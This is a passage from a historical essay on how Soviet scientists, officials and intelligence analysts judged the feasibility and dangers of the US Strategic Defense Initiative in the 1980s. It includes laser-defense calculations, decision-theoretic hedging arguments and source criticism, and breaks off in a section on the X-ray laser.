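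The evidence for this is thin. Podvig relies on a 2002 interview with Nikolay Detinov, co-author of a book on how the Soviet Union made arms control decisions, and on a December 1986 memo about a statement by Robert Gates of the CIA. He does not cite the commission's report itself. The memo is also a later account, though it was written less than four years after the speech. Detinov also told Podvig that the internal reports recommended more research on directed energy, and that recommendation made even a skeptical report useful to an industry seeking funding.

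### What Terra-3 had taught them

Soviet skeptics had an advantage over most of their American counterparts because their country had already tried to build a laser defense and failed. *Academician Basov, high-power lasers and the antimissile defence problem* (Zarubin, 2002) describes a large research program that ran from 1964 to 1978 under Nikolai Basov, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the physics behind the laser. Academy institutes and defense design bureaus built many high-energy lasers, formed new research teams and expanded their test facilities.

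The main test center for the missile defense project, Terra-3, was at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, and had ruby and carbon dioxide lasers. According to *Terra-3*, an entry in an online spaceflight encyclopedia, the lasers' energy was too low to stop missiles, and their first realistic use was blinding satellites' optical sensors. Podvig writes that the project ended in 1978 after it failed to show the performance needed to intercept a warhead. Soviet designers discussed other beam weapons against missiles and satellites during the 1970s, but officials rejected them all.

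The website Military Review quotes Basov as saying in 1994 that the program had proved lasers could not bring down a missile's warhead, though the work had greatly improved the lasers themselves. The same page has a photograph, from a history of Soviet high-energy lasers, of Velikhov addressing a scientific council in the late 1970s. He was evidently familiar with this work well before he had to judge the American version.

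Terra-3's failure does not show that SDI would have failed, however. Terra-3 was aimed at warheads, while SDI's lasers would have fired at boosters, which are much easier to burn through. Soviet experts did learn firsthand from the failure how far a laboratory laser is from a weapon. Podvig thinks this raised a reasonable question about why the Americans should do any better, but this is his inference, and he quotes nobody on the commission making the argument.

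### The military's own studies

The armed forces made their own inquiries rather than relying only on Velikhov. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, recalled in his memoirs that Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov held a series of meetings with Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Academy of Sciences. Podvig thinks they probably took place in 1983. Departments in the services' research institutes also studied SDI, and in December 1985 an "SDI study group" from the Air Defense Forces gave a briefing. Vitalii Kataev, the party adviser whose papers Podvig used, wrote it up.

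Podvig describes the overall Soviet view of the technology as skeptical but gives few details of what the officers calculated. The timing of the Air Defense Forces' briefing also limits how much that study can explain, because the Soviet leadership had approved a large program of missile defense research five months earlier, in July 1985.

### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

Far more is known about the public studies. In May 1983 a conference at the Academy of Sciences founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, with Velikhov as chairman. Most of its approximately 25 members had no particular knowledge of missile defense. They included geneticists, a vice president of an agricultural academy and the director of the Hermitage Museum.

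A smaller working group did the technical work, led by Roald Sagdeev, a plasma physicist who directed the Academy's Institute of Space Research, and Andrei Kokoshin, a specialist on American military policy at the Institute of USA and Canadian Studies. The group issued its report in November 1983, and an English summary appeared in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984). Velikhov repeated the main figures in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 1984, alongside the American critique by Garwin and Pike.

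The group began with a modest system that it thought the United States could develop in eight to ten years. Each station would carry a 5-megawatt laser and a 4-meter mirror. With 18 stations in orbit and two in range of the launch sites, the system could destroy about 15 missiles in 100 seconds. If the Soviet Union spread its launches over 15 minutes, the system could destroy up to 100 missiles. The group thought it feasible to harden the missiles to withstand 10 to 20 kilojoules per square centimeter, and said this would make the system useless.

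The relations in the previous section support this. If the laser has the same wavelength as Carter's, it delivers about a quarter of a kilojoule per square centimeter each second at 2,000 kilometers. Burning through a missile that can absorb 10 kilojoules per square centimeter then takes about 41 seconds, so two stations could destroy four of the Soviet Union's 1,400 missiles in 100 seconds. If each missile can absorb twice as much energy, they could destroy two.

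The group then concluded that destroying 1,000 missiles in 100 seconds would require a 60-megawatt laser, a 15-meter mirror and 700 to 800 tons of fuel on each station, up from 45 tons on the modest version. The United States would need a rocket much larger than the space shuttle to launch these stations. About 50 of them in polar orbits might be enough, though the group reached these figures by assuming that every part worked perfectly. Particle beams and microwave weapons were further off, and the group was also critical of X-ray lasers.

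This estimate is close to Carter's, published several months later, although the individual numbers look quite different. Multiplying the number of stations by the laser's power and the square of the mirror's diameter gives a rough measure of a whole constellation's capability. The diameter is squared because doubling it helps as much as quadrupling the power.

| | Sagdeev and Kokoshin's group (1983) | Carter (1984) |
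|---|---|---|
| Missiles to destroy | 1,000 in 100 seconds | 1,400 in 150 seconds |
| Kills needed per second | 10 | 9.3 |
| Laser power | 60 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Mirror diameter | 15 meters | 10 meters |
| Stations in orbit | About 50 | 160 |
| Stations × power × diameter squared | 675,000 | 320,000 |

The Soviet constellation is about twice as powerful as Carter's for nearly the same task. Some of the difference is expected because fewer stations must fire from farther away. Velikhov's article does not give the missile hardness assumed for the larger design, so the two estimates could agree partly by chance. Even so, a factor of two is small in a field where the Union of Concerned Scientists had to correct its satellite count by a factor of eight.

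The Soviet group also did the Pentagon's three-layer calculation, in which 10 of 10,000 warheads get through. The Pentagon later used this result to argue for building several layers, but Velikhov used it to cast doubt on the whole project, because ten warheads could do tremendous damage.

### Cost claims

The Soviet group estimated that a single layer would cost about $400 billion, or $8 billion per station. Garwin and Pike estimated perhaps $500 billion for the space-based part of a defense. Neither estimate could be very exact, because nobody had designed the machines, but the Soviet one was not inflated by the standards of American critics.

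The claims about countermeasures deserve much less trust. In 1983 the group said the Soviet Union could defeat the system for 1 or 2 percent of its cost, or $4 billion to $8 billion. In December 1985 Velikhov told a Moscow news conference that Soviet scientists were developing responses twice as cost-effective as SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. That is a far smaller advantage than the fifty or a hundred to one implied by the 1983 estimate. In 1986 a panel of Soviet scientists published a more detailed list of responses, including orbiting mines, lasers and new missiles, and promised to beat the system for "a fraction" of its price, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported.

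There is some evidence that Soviet officials privately expected countermeasures to be cheap. Podvig found an internal estimate that a package consisting mainly of antisatellite weapons would cost less than 1 percent as much as the Soviet Union's own program of space-based defenses. But that program's budget also covered almost every Soviet launcher and satellite project, including the Mir space station, so the percentage is misleadingly low. The package would cost about 5 percent as much as the Soviet ground-based defense program, which is probably a fairer comparison.

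### Contacts with American scientists

Sagdeev was in Washington the week before Reagan's speech, discussing antisatellite weapons and strategic stability with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. Some of the Americans had held senior advisory posts at the White House, and none of them gave any sign the speech was coming. In his *Interview with Roald Sagdeev* (1987), filmed for the television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he recalled reading about the speech in a newspaper on the flight home. He and his colleagues realized they had a "critical mass" of experts on the plane and decided to assess the proposal themselves. They had a first draft by the summer.

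Contacts between Soviet and American scientists then increased. A delegation from the Federation of American Scientists visited the Soviet committee in late 1983. Velikhov went to the United States that December to testify on the climatic effects of nuclear war, and spent several more days with American scientists in Washington, Princeton and Boston. The two sides planned one joint study on weapons in space and another on strengthening the ABM Treaty. In November 1986 a delegation from RAND, a research institute that did work for the US Air Force, visited Sagdeev's institute at his invitation.

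Frank von Hippel, the American federation's chairman, read the summary of the Soviet report and found its conclusions similar to those of American critics such as Garwin. He saw no indication that the report drew on secret Soviet research, even though some of the committee's leaders may have had access to it. Its calculations were based on basic physics, and it cited Western publications such as *Aviation Week* for particular devices. Von Hippel pointed out that American critics with security clearances worked in much the same way.

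Americans also borrowed from Soviet work. Garwin and Pike could find no recent unclassified American technical source on X-ray lasers, so they used a 1981 paper from a Soviet physics journal.

The agreement between the two groups is less impressive because they did not work in isolation. Soviet scientists read about American lasers in American magazines and discussed them mostly with Americans who opposed SDI. Kokoshin cited the doubts of "the overwhelming majority of American specialists" as evidence for his own position. But the Soviet group did not simply copy published American estimates. Its report came out about four months before the first study by the Union of Concerned Scientists, and its station count was far below that panel's original estimate of 2,400.

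The exchanges were also skewed toward discussing American programs. The Soviet Union published nothing like *Aviation Week*, so both sides knew much more about American weapons than about Soviet ones. Von Hippel worried that this focus implicitly supported Moscow's claim that it only ever responded to American programs.

### How far to trust the sources

The Soviet committee served the government's campaign against SDI, and its members' statements about Soviet programs were unreliable. When a reporter asked in December 1985 whether Moscow would try to match SDI, Velikhov replied that the country was "not getting involved in any adventures," although the leadership had approved its large research program on layered defenses five months earlier. In his 1987 interview, Sagdeev also denied that the Soviet Union was doing the same thing as the Americans. He may not have known about the secret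 decision, but his denial was wrong about what the government had approved in 1985. In another interview for the series, *Interview with Evgeny Velikhov* (1986), Velikhov defended the official position on antisatellite tests, so he was acting as a government spokesman as well as a scientific critic.

Anyone can check a calculation of how quickly a 5-megawatt laser would heat a missile, so the motives of the person who made it do not turn the physics into propaganda. But foreign readers had to take on trust any claims about what the Soviet Union was building or what its countermeasures would cost.

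FitzGerald tried to separate belief from propaganda by using only major official publications written for Soviet readers, because other Western analysts had argued that Moscow could hardly mislead its own officers on a large scale just to fool foreigners. This was a sensible precaution, but many of the statements she collected give little information about engineering. Since a speech by Leonid Brezhnev in 1977, Soviet doctrine had held that neither side could protect itself from retaliation in a nuclear war. A colonel who declared in 1985 that no missile defense could work might therefore have been repeating doctrine rather than drawing on a study of lasers.

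The wording was also inconsistent. FitzGerald found that Kokoshin called a reliable defense doubtful on one occasion, practically impossible on another and impossible on a third. Soviet writers were most categorical when discussing a perfect shield. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the working group, argued that a defense of the population was meaningless unless it was 100 percent reliable. SDI was bound to fail by that standard, but this does not show whether a defense could stop half the missiles.

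Memoirs and late interviews have the opposite weakness. Akhromeyev's recollections appeared in 1992, and Detinov spoke to Podvig ten years later. By then SDI had put no weapons in space, so former officials had good reason to remember having doubted it. Podvig notes that they usually insist they recognized SDI's limits very early, but also admit that it seriously worried the leadership. Both may be true, but these accounts cannot establish when the skepticism began or how widely officials shared it.

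The Kataev papers are better evidence, because officials produced them at the time and for internal use. They are good for dates, decisions and program plans, but they are one man's collection, from the part of the Communist Party apparatus that dealt with the defense industry, and they cannot show what every member of the leadership privately thought. A subject's absence from an agenda is weak evidence that nobody was discussing it elsewhere. Podvig considers it "almost certain" that the secret Velikhov report reached conclusions very close to the public ones. It probably did, since Velikhov chaired both bodies, but Podvig is inferring the contents of a document he does not quote.

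The strongest evidence that Soviet skepticism was real is Terra-3, the Soviet Union's own laser missile defense project. The Soviet Union gave up on it five years before Reagan's 1983 speech, when there was no American program to discredit.

### Soviet and American skeptics compared

The technical record does not support the common view that, unlike the American scientists who dismissed SDI, officials in Moscow credulously took Reagan at his word. The Velikhov commission's date of about 2000 is close to the outlook of Bloembergen and colleagues, who thought in 1987 that even an informed decision on beam weapons was at least ten years away. The public Soviet group was slightly more optimistic, since it allowed for a modest prototype by the early 1990s.

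Skeptics in both countries also agreed on the most important point, that the Soviet Union could toughen its missiles and attack the satellites for less than it would cost to build the defense. Sagdeev judged SDI by the same two tests that Nitze had set for the Reagan administration, survivability and cost at the margin. His group advised the Soviet government to prepare countermeasures rather than build a similar system. He still wanted laser research to continue, because attacking a space defense required largely the same technology as building one.

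Doubts about the program also came from inside the Pentagon. In November 1983 Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's chief engineer, told a congressional committee that it would be "staggered" by the cost of deployment. He showed a chart of 12 problems and compared the difficulty of each to that of the Manhattan Project or the moon landing, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The larger difference was in how the two countries debated the issue. Soviet advocates of missile defense, mainly in the defense industry, made their case in secret. In the United States, Jastrow and the weapons laboratories publicly attacked the Union of Concerned Scientists' satellite count until the group corrected it. FitzGerald found that Soviet writings on SDI followed a single line with no self-criticism, so Velikhov could change his estimate of the cost of countermeasures from year to year without having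 to explain why.

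## Why a defense judged unworkable still looked dangerous

Soviet skeptics mostly doubted that SDI could protect American cities from a full attack. They could still worry that it would weaken a smaller Soviet retaliation, put lasers above Soviet territory, or lead to some other useful weapon. Each of these outcomes had its own probability, so a single estimate of whether SDI would work cannot explain the Soviet response.

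### A leaky shield after a first strike

The earliest Soviet objection was that even a poor defense helps the side that strikes first. Suppose the Soviet Union has 10,000 warheads and an American defense stops 80 percent of incoming warheads. If the Soviet Union fires them all, 2,000 get through and the defense has failed. If the United States strikes first and leaves the Soviet Union only 1,000 warheads to fire in retaliation, 200 get through.

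In this example, the first strike eliminates most of the warheads, removing 9,000 while the shield stops another 800. Because the shield stops a fixed percentage, it reduces both attacks by the same factor of five. It makes striking first more attractive only if American leaders would accept being hit by 200 warheads but not by 1,000.

The argument is stronger if the shield has a fixed capacity. If it can destroy at most 800 warheads, 9,200 of the 10,000 get through, but only 200 of the 1,000. In a 1984 passage that FitzGerald quotes, Alexei Arbatov similarly argued that a space-based system would cope much better with a weakened, "scattered" retaliation than with a massive, coordinated strike. Velikhov named the weapons that would weaken the retaliation, including the MX, the Trident II submarine missile and the American missiles going to Europe.

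American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defenses. In a period estimate that Podvig quotes, they doubted that Moscow would trust its defenses against a full American attack, but thought it would still see "considerable value in reducing the impact of a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack." The Soviet argument is therefore hard to dismiss as a pretext.

SDI's supporters used similar numbers to argue that the shield would make war less likely. As Caldwell (2012) summarizes their case, three or four layers that each stop 80 percent of what reaches them would let through 1 percent or less of an attack, making a Soviet planner much less confident in a first strike. This arithmetic, like the Pentagon's, assumes that the layers fail independently. Both sides could be right, because the shield makes a Soviet first strike less attractive and an American one more attractive. Which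 effect matters more depends on which country seems more likely to attack first.

Soviet writers weakened their argument by also insisting that their retaliation would succeed. In 1984, his last year as chief of the General Staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov said that even a limited number of surviving warheads would inflict unacceptable damage. The arithmetic supports him, since 200 average warheads out of 10,000 would carry twice the megatonnage that could get through under Carter's standard for a nearly perfect defense.

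Some Soviet writers resolved the contradiction by arguing that even an unworkable shield could be dangerous if American leaders believed it worked. Arbatov wrote that it would create "a possibility, or the illusion of a possibility," of escaping retaliation. Colonel L. Semeyko of the Institute of USA and Canadian Studies warned that such an illusory hope could tempt someone to start a war. Others, including Kokoshin, thought the shield might encourage Washington to fight a limited nuclear war in Europe.

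Nearly all of this evidence comes from public statements. The accusation in March 1983 came from an existing theory about offense and defense that both governments had accepted in the ABM Treaty. It was not based on a calculation of what SDI could do, because the military had not yet assessed the system. Soviet leaders may have believed the accusation, but it reveals little about how well they expected the system to perform.

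### Weapons that could strike the ground

Westwick argues that Soviet leaders also feared SDI as an offensive weapon. Decoys and spinning missiles might defeat a shield, but they would not stop a laser aimed at the ground. An orbiting 25-megawatt laser that could deliver a kilojoule per square centimeter to a rising missile might deliver similar energy to targets below, enough to start fires or kill people. Weapons designers were also discussing nuclear explosives that channel their energy in one direction. In one scenario, a one-kiloton bomb in high orbit would emit a microwave pulse that could destroy electronics across an area larger than Moscow.

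A system that defended poorly against missiles could still be useful for attacking parked aircraft. A missile defense has a few minutes to destroy hundreds of moving targets, at a time the enemy chooses. Parked aircraft are stationary, and the attacker can wait for a satellite to come into range. The modest 18-station system that Sagdeev and Kokoshin's group described in 1983 would have been useless against hardened missiles, but hardening missiles does not protect an airfield. Hitting many targets at the same instant would be more difficult, because most of the satellites would again be out of range.

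The speed of an attack from space was itself frightening. A Soviet general, G. G. Batenin, told a disarmament meeting in 1986 that one could come "in nanoseconds," leaving the General Staff no time for decisions. He was exaggerating, since light travels only 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, but a beam from low orbit would still arrive within a few hundredths of a second. Westwick adds that Moscow might have found it hard to threaten nuclear retaliation credibly, because destroying New York would be difficult to justify if the attack on Moscow had used only microwaves.

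Soviet scientists and leaders repeatedly warned that a space-based defense could also be used to attack. A 1983 draft by Sagdeev and Kokoshin's group said such a system could serve "as a direct weapon of attack," and the version published in 1984 had a chapter on the subject that emphasized blinding command centers and disrupting communications. In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon that could deliver a disarming strike "practically instantly." Soviet negotiators sought to ban weapons that could hit the Earth from space, as well as space-based missile defenses and antisatellite weapons.

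All of these statements were addressed to foreigners or to the public, or soon reached them. There is less evidence of private belief. A Soviet laser scientist spoke of "hotheads" at the missile-building ministry's central research institute who accepted speculation about offensive uses. Westwick also identifies Nikolai Chervov as one of the main believers. Chervov's department of the General Staff helped prepare final arms control documents, so his views could have had considerable influence.

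Soviet weapons designers provide better evidence, because they had been working on the same idea. The Energia design bureau had designed a battle station to attack targets on the ground. A 1976 government decision cited by Podvig called for exploring weapons for combat "in space and from space." People who had considered building such a weapon could easily suspect the Americans of doing the same. In an earlier version of his study, Podvig (2013) writes that SDI's reliance on equipment in orbit convinced Soviet leaders that their existing suspicions of the American space program were justified.

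Some American analysts thought the danger was real. Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, of the research firm R&D Associates, calculated in 1985 that lasers powerful enough for missile defense could burn down a city in minutes. After Gorbachev raised the subject at the Geneva summit that November, Nitze told Secretary of State George Shultz that the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced."

Three physicists from a National Academy of Sciences committee, Richard Garwin, Charles Townes and Richard Muller, briefed the State Department in March 1986 and were less worried. They judged lasers inefficient at starting fires and ineffective against missile silos. Lasers could damage aircraft or submarines in port and blind people over large areas, but nuclear missiles were much more effective strategically. The committee therefore saw no need to negotiate separate limits on space-strike weapons.

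This was a good reason for the United States not to want such a weapon, but it was less reassuring to the Soviet Union, which might be the target. The Soviets already faced American nuclear missiles, and lasers would have added the threat of an attack with almost no warning. Westwick presents this fear as one of several causes of the Soviet response, and his evidence supports that better than it would support a claim that the fear was decisive.

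### By-products and past American successes

Even if SDI failed as a defense, it could also leave the United States with better technology. Soviet officers had already reasoned this way about the Space Shuttle. Colonel V. Gorenko, whom FitzGerald quotes, predicted that solving the Shuttle's technical problems would lead to more powerful military launchers and, around the end of the century, to crewed spacecraft for combat. SDI might have produced better sensors and computers, or a laser that could destroy satellites but not missiles. But there is little Soviet evidence that officials applied this reasoning to SDI.

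The evidence for a broader fear of falling behind is mostly inference. FitzGerald argues that Moscow valued the ABM Treaty partly because it avoided a technological competition that the Soviet Union would probably lose, and gave it time to catch up. Podvig wrote in his earlier version that Soviet behavior in negotiations was "not inconsistent" with concern about American technological superiority. This is weak support, since other motives could explain the same behavior.

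Soviet officials publicly denied that they were behind. Kokoshin said the Pentagon had no chance of gaining an advantage in this field, and Gorbachev said the country could develop any type of weapon if it had to. These statements are weak evidence, since a government that expected to lose a race would be unlikely to admit it. The internal record is more informative, and Podvig found that shifting resources from military to civilian uses did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988. If fear of an unaffordable race had been the main concern in 1985, it would probably have appeared in these discussions earlier.

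Western analysts also attributed Soviet concern to respect for past American successes, from the atomic bomb to cruise missiles. Westwick reports this explanation but cites no Soviet document for it. The closest Soviet evidence is from 1984, when the defense industry won approval for an antisatellite missile with what Podvig calls a "proven argument", that the Soviet Union had to develop systems like those of the United States. An official could accept that argument without checking whether the American weapon would work.

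American missile defense had a much less impressive record than American weapons in general, and Soviet engineers had failed with their own project, Terra-3. Someone who judged SDI by the history of missile defense would have thought it less likely to work than someone who judged it by the history of the atomic bomb.

### The time needed to respond

Countermeasures also take years to build, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union was partway through a cycle of replacing its strategic weapons that had begun around 1983. New countermeasures had to go into the next generation, which planners did not expect to deploy until about the mid-1990s.

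This schedule made early decisions important even for skeptics. If each generation lasted about 12 years, designers who left a countermeasure out of the mid-1990s missiles might have to wait until about 2007 to add it. The Velikhov commission expected beam weapons in about 2000 at the earliest, between those two dates, so engineers would have to settle their designs long before anyone knew whether the American lasers worked.

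Long lead times are a good reason to start research early, but they do not explain why Soviet leaders attacked SDI so fiercely in public. The lead times also applied mainly to changes in the missiles, since the Soviet Union already had an antisatellite weapon that it could modernize on a separate schedule.

Soviet countermeasure planning is better documented than fear of American ingenuity, because officials recorded deadlines at the time. Their plans called for preliminary research results by the end of the 1980s. Podvig's claim that these plans fitted SDI into the missile replacement schedule relies on a 2002 interview with Vladimir Dvorkin, a former director of the missile forces' research institute.

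### When a hedge is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows why someone who doubted SDI might still prepare for it. Suppose a working American system would inflict a loss of 100 on the Soviet Union, in whatever unit one likes. A hedge that averts the whole loss is better than doing nothing when:

probability that the system works × avoided loss > cost of the hedge

A cheap countermeasure costing 2 therefore pays at any probability above 2 percent. A rival defense system costing 20 pays only above 20 percent.

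| Probability that SDI works | Expected loss | Net gain from countermeasure | Net gain from rival system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 | 3 | −15 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 48 | 30 |

A skeptic who gives the American shield a 5 percent chance of working and a believer who gives it 50 percent should both want decoys, and they disagree only about whether building a rival shield is better than nothing. Developing decoys therefore reveals very little about how likely a government thinks the American shield is to work, while building its own shield reveals more, provided that it is responding to the threat and not to pressure from its own industry.

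The real cost gap may have been even larger, because the Soviets internally estimated that the antisatellite package would cost about 5 percent as much as ground-based defenses, rather than the 10 percent in this example.

The calculation depends on several strong assumptions, including that both measures avert the whole loss. If they do, even the believer should prefer the countermeasure, because it does the same job for a tenth of the price. The believer has to doubt the countermeasure to choose the rival system. If the countermeasure averted only 60 percent of the loss, its net gain at 50 percent would fall to 28, slightly below the rival system's 30.

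Another assumption is that the loss follows automatically if SDI works. In the first-strike argument, however, the United States must also decide to exploit its shield. If the shield has a 50 percent chance of working, and there is a 5 percent chance that the United States would then exploit it, the combined probability is 2.5 percent. At that probability, the countermeasure is barely worth its cost, and the rival system costs eight times the expected loss.

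The calculation also ignores how the United States might react. A Soviet hedge could prompt more American spending and leave both countries worse off. Finally, the result depends heavily on the assumed size of the loss. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, the rival system would be worth building even at a probability of 5 percent. Officials who consider the loss of the retaliatory force almost infinite can use this reasoning to justify nearly any program.

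### Why new evidence did not settle the dispute

Skeptics and believers could look at the same test, reason correctly, and still disagree. Suppose a successful test is 1.5 times likelier if the system is feasible than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, says to multiply the odds of feasibility by 1.5:

- A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. These become 1.5 to 19, or about 7 percent.
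- A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1. These become 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent.

Both people are now more confident, but the gap between them has grown from 45 to about 53 percentage points. The skeptic would need four independent results of this strength to pass the 20 percent threshold for the rival system, and eight to pass 50 percent. Repeated tests of one interceptor against similar targets would not count as independent, because they mostly confirm the same ability.

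The Army's successful interception in June 1984 may have been evidence of roughly this kind, though the figure of 1.5 is only illustrative. A hit was somewhat more likely if the United States was going to master missile defense, but it could easily have happened even if decoys and attacks on satellites were going to defeat the finished system. Much stronger evidence would have required a test of the whole defense against a realistic attack, which nobody could conduct.

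Failed tests would have been just as indecisive. A failed test that divided the odds by 1.5 would lower the skeptic's estimate from 5 percent to about 3 percent. That is still above the 2 percent threshold, so the skeptic would keep the cheap countermeasure.

### Misperception and worst-case reasoning

Governments sometimes estimate threats less carefully than this. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how a country can be deterred by a danger it has largely imagined. In the 1930s, British leaders feared that Germany would destroy London from the air at the start of a war. They overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, mainly because they extrapolated from a few raids in the First World War. The German air force was in fact designed mostly to support ground troops.

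Jervis argues that this mistake survived because it was useful. The Royal Air Force's existence as a separate service depended on the belief that bombing could win wars. Supporters of appeasement could use the threat of bombing to argue that war would be too destructive, and their opponents could use it to demand more aircraft.

The Soviet missile-building ministry had a similar interest in taking SDI seriously, because it wanted a large space program of its own. But the Soviet leadership had skeptical studies of SDI, while nobody in Britain had produced a competing estimate of the bombing threat. If Soviet leaders overestimated the danger, they did so despite having better advice than the British had.

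Worst-case reasoning can produce alarm even when the technical estimates are sound. Gorbachev told Reagan in his June 1985 letter that "any weapon system is evaluated by its capabilities," and that neither side would rely on assurances of good intentions. Military planners commonly follow this rule. In the hedging example, a planner who follows it assumes that the United States would certainly exploit a working shield, which raises the combined probability from 2.5 percent to 50 percent and makes the rival system look worthwhile.

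Some American supporters of SDI were counting on Soviet planners to overestimate the United States. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* recommended exploiting "classic military prudence," the tendency of planners to overestimate an opponent, to make Moscow more cautious in a crisis. The same tendency also produced alarm, as these supporters could have expected.

Reagan replied to Gorbachev that the United States did not intend to use SDI to gain an advantage. Jervis observes that leaders usually think their peaceful intentions are obvious to others. In 1950, for example, American leaders thought it was clear that they would not threaten China if they conquered North Korea. The Chinese did not believe this and entered the war.

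Jervis's argument against American fears of a Soviet first strike also counts against Soviet fears of an American one. The American fears rested on calculations that assumed hundreds of missiles would launch in close coordination and be as accurate in war as on test ranges. He pointed out that no leader had ever acted under such great uncertainty. An American president planning a first strike would have faced the same uncertainty, and would also have had to trust a shield that nobody had tested in war.

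Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, asked whether the superpowers were mainly afraid of each other. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure, even if neither wants to attack. He thought this might describe the nuclear competition after the mid-1960s, with both governments driven by "nightmares of inferiority," but doubted that it explained the Cold War as a whole, which he saw as closer to a clash of social systems. He also warned that fear and ambition can produce the same hostile behavior, so Soviet hostility to SDI does not by itself prove that Moscow was afraid.

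### Propaganda and bargaining

The Soviet government may also have exaggerated its alarm. It condemned SDI before any experts had assessed it. FitzGerald notes that Soviet commentators routinely made many of the same charges against any new American military initiative, and had complained about the "militarization of space" since the late 1960s. Propaganda and existing doctrine explain the speed and wording of the 1983 response better than a specific fear of SDI does.

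Gorbachev's private remarks suggest that Soviet alarm over SDI was real. In March 1986, he asked his advisers whether they should be so afraid of it and added that "we should overcome our obsession with it." It would have been strange to say this if everyone in the room knew the alarm was an act. The quotation comes from a memoir by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, so it is weaker evidence than an official record, but it is still some of the best there is.

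It is harder to rule out that Moscow exaggerated its fears to gain bargaining leverage. Podvig found no sign in the documents that it ever considered trading its strategic forces for limits on SDI, and its negotiating positions changed little between 1983 and the agreement to resume talks in late 1984. He concludes that Soviet leaders saw SDI mainly as an obstacle to reducing offensive weapons. This is good evidence against the idea that they would do anything to stop the program, but weaker evidence against exaggeration, because a government that overstates its fears to win concessions will also try to avoid making any.

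Westwick points out that the Soviet fixation on SDI gave the Americans more leverage, so exaggeration would have been a poor tactic. But governments sometimes adopt tactics that backfire. Soviet officials understood the bargaining value of weapons. In 1989 and 1990, the defense industry defended one of its antisatellite systems partly as leverage in negotiations.

Soviet leaders also had a domestic reason to want limits on SDI, even if it never worked. According to Podvig, they could not resist their own defense industry's pressure for a similar program, and they lacked confidence in their ability to control it. They also understood the dangers of complex technical systems. An agreement restricting SDI would have deprived the industry of one of its best arguments for building more weapons.

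## How secrecy and exaggerated claims distorted each side's estimates

For most of the 1980s, neither government could inspect the other's laboratories, so each judged the rival program from speeches, budgets, tests, satellite images and scientists' testimony. Much of this evidence would have looked about the same whether the weapons were nearly ready or unworkable.

### What each side could observe

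Soviet analysts could read congressional testimony in which American officials argued about SDI, the program's published budget, and trade press descriptions of its lasers. But the budget mainly reflected American priorities and was a poor guide to technical progress. Congress more than doubled SDI's annual funding between fiscal 1985 and fiscal 1987, yet in 1987 the American Physical Society's study group reported that even the most advanced laser was at least a hundred times too weak for missile defense.

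Official schedules were a worse guide. By June 1987 the SDI Organization had endorsed a plan to deploy defenses in three phases, beginning in 1992–95 and adding beam weapons in orbit from 1999, according to CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987). Some Soviet officials said they feared an even faster deployment. CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* relays a Soviet argument that within two years the United States would have the rockets to put interceptors in orbit quickly. The United States never deployed such interceptors. The Soviets made this argument while justifying their demand for limits on SDI, so they may have overstated their concern.

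American analysts had less information. Satellites could photograph buildings and radars but not the equipment inside, so the CIA relied partly on secondhand reports. It learned of a fivefold increase in funding for "space defense" research in 1984, and of a man who had received six times as much money for SDI-related research as the year before. A Soviet academician said that the government was assigning top graduates of certain technical schools to work on countering SDI. These reports were evidence that Moscow cared about the subject, but not that its lasers worked. CIA analysts admitted "important gaps" in their understanding of Soviet beam research and could not estimate what Moscow was spending on missile defense research.

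Each government also used the other's effort to justify its own, so spending could rise in both countries even if their lasers did not improve. In a 1985 pamphlet, reproduced with Gershwin's *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense* (1986), the State and Defense Departments called SDI a "prudent and necessary response" to Soviet missile defense work. The Soviet defense industry pointed to American programs when it lobbied for similar ones.

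Tests and expert testimony were potentially better evidence, because a test shows whether an interceptor hits its target, and a physicist who has seen the data can judge how well a laser performed. But outsiders had to trust the people reporting the results, and in two American cases insiders accused colleagues of misleading the government.

### The X-ray laser

The X-ray laser was a beam weapon powered by a nuclear explosion. The bomb's radiation would turn thin metal rods around it into hot plasma, and each rod would emit a burst of X-rays along its length just before the blast destroyed the device. Designers hoped to attack many missiles with one bomb by pointing the rods in different directions. Westwick writes that weapons of this general kind were expected to deliver a thousand times as much energy per unit area as an ordinary nuclear explosion.

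Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California set their goals in terms of brightness, the beam's power per unit of solid angle. A beam with a tenth of the angular spread is brighter because it puts the same energy on a hundredth of the area. The first design, Excalibur, had a fixed brightness goal. In 1984, calculations on a different idea led to Super-Excalibur, which had a much higher goal.

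Edward Teller, a founder of the laboratory, and his colleague Lowell Wood promoted the device to senior officials. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reconstructs their claims. In December 1983 Teller wrote to Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he told Nitze that a single module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles rose into its field of view. That design, Super-Excalibur, was still mostly theory, and Livermore had not yet tested it in a nuclear explosion. In April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, on how many beams the weapon could aim independently and how much energy earlier tests had supposedly achieved.

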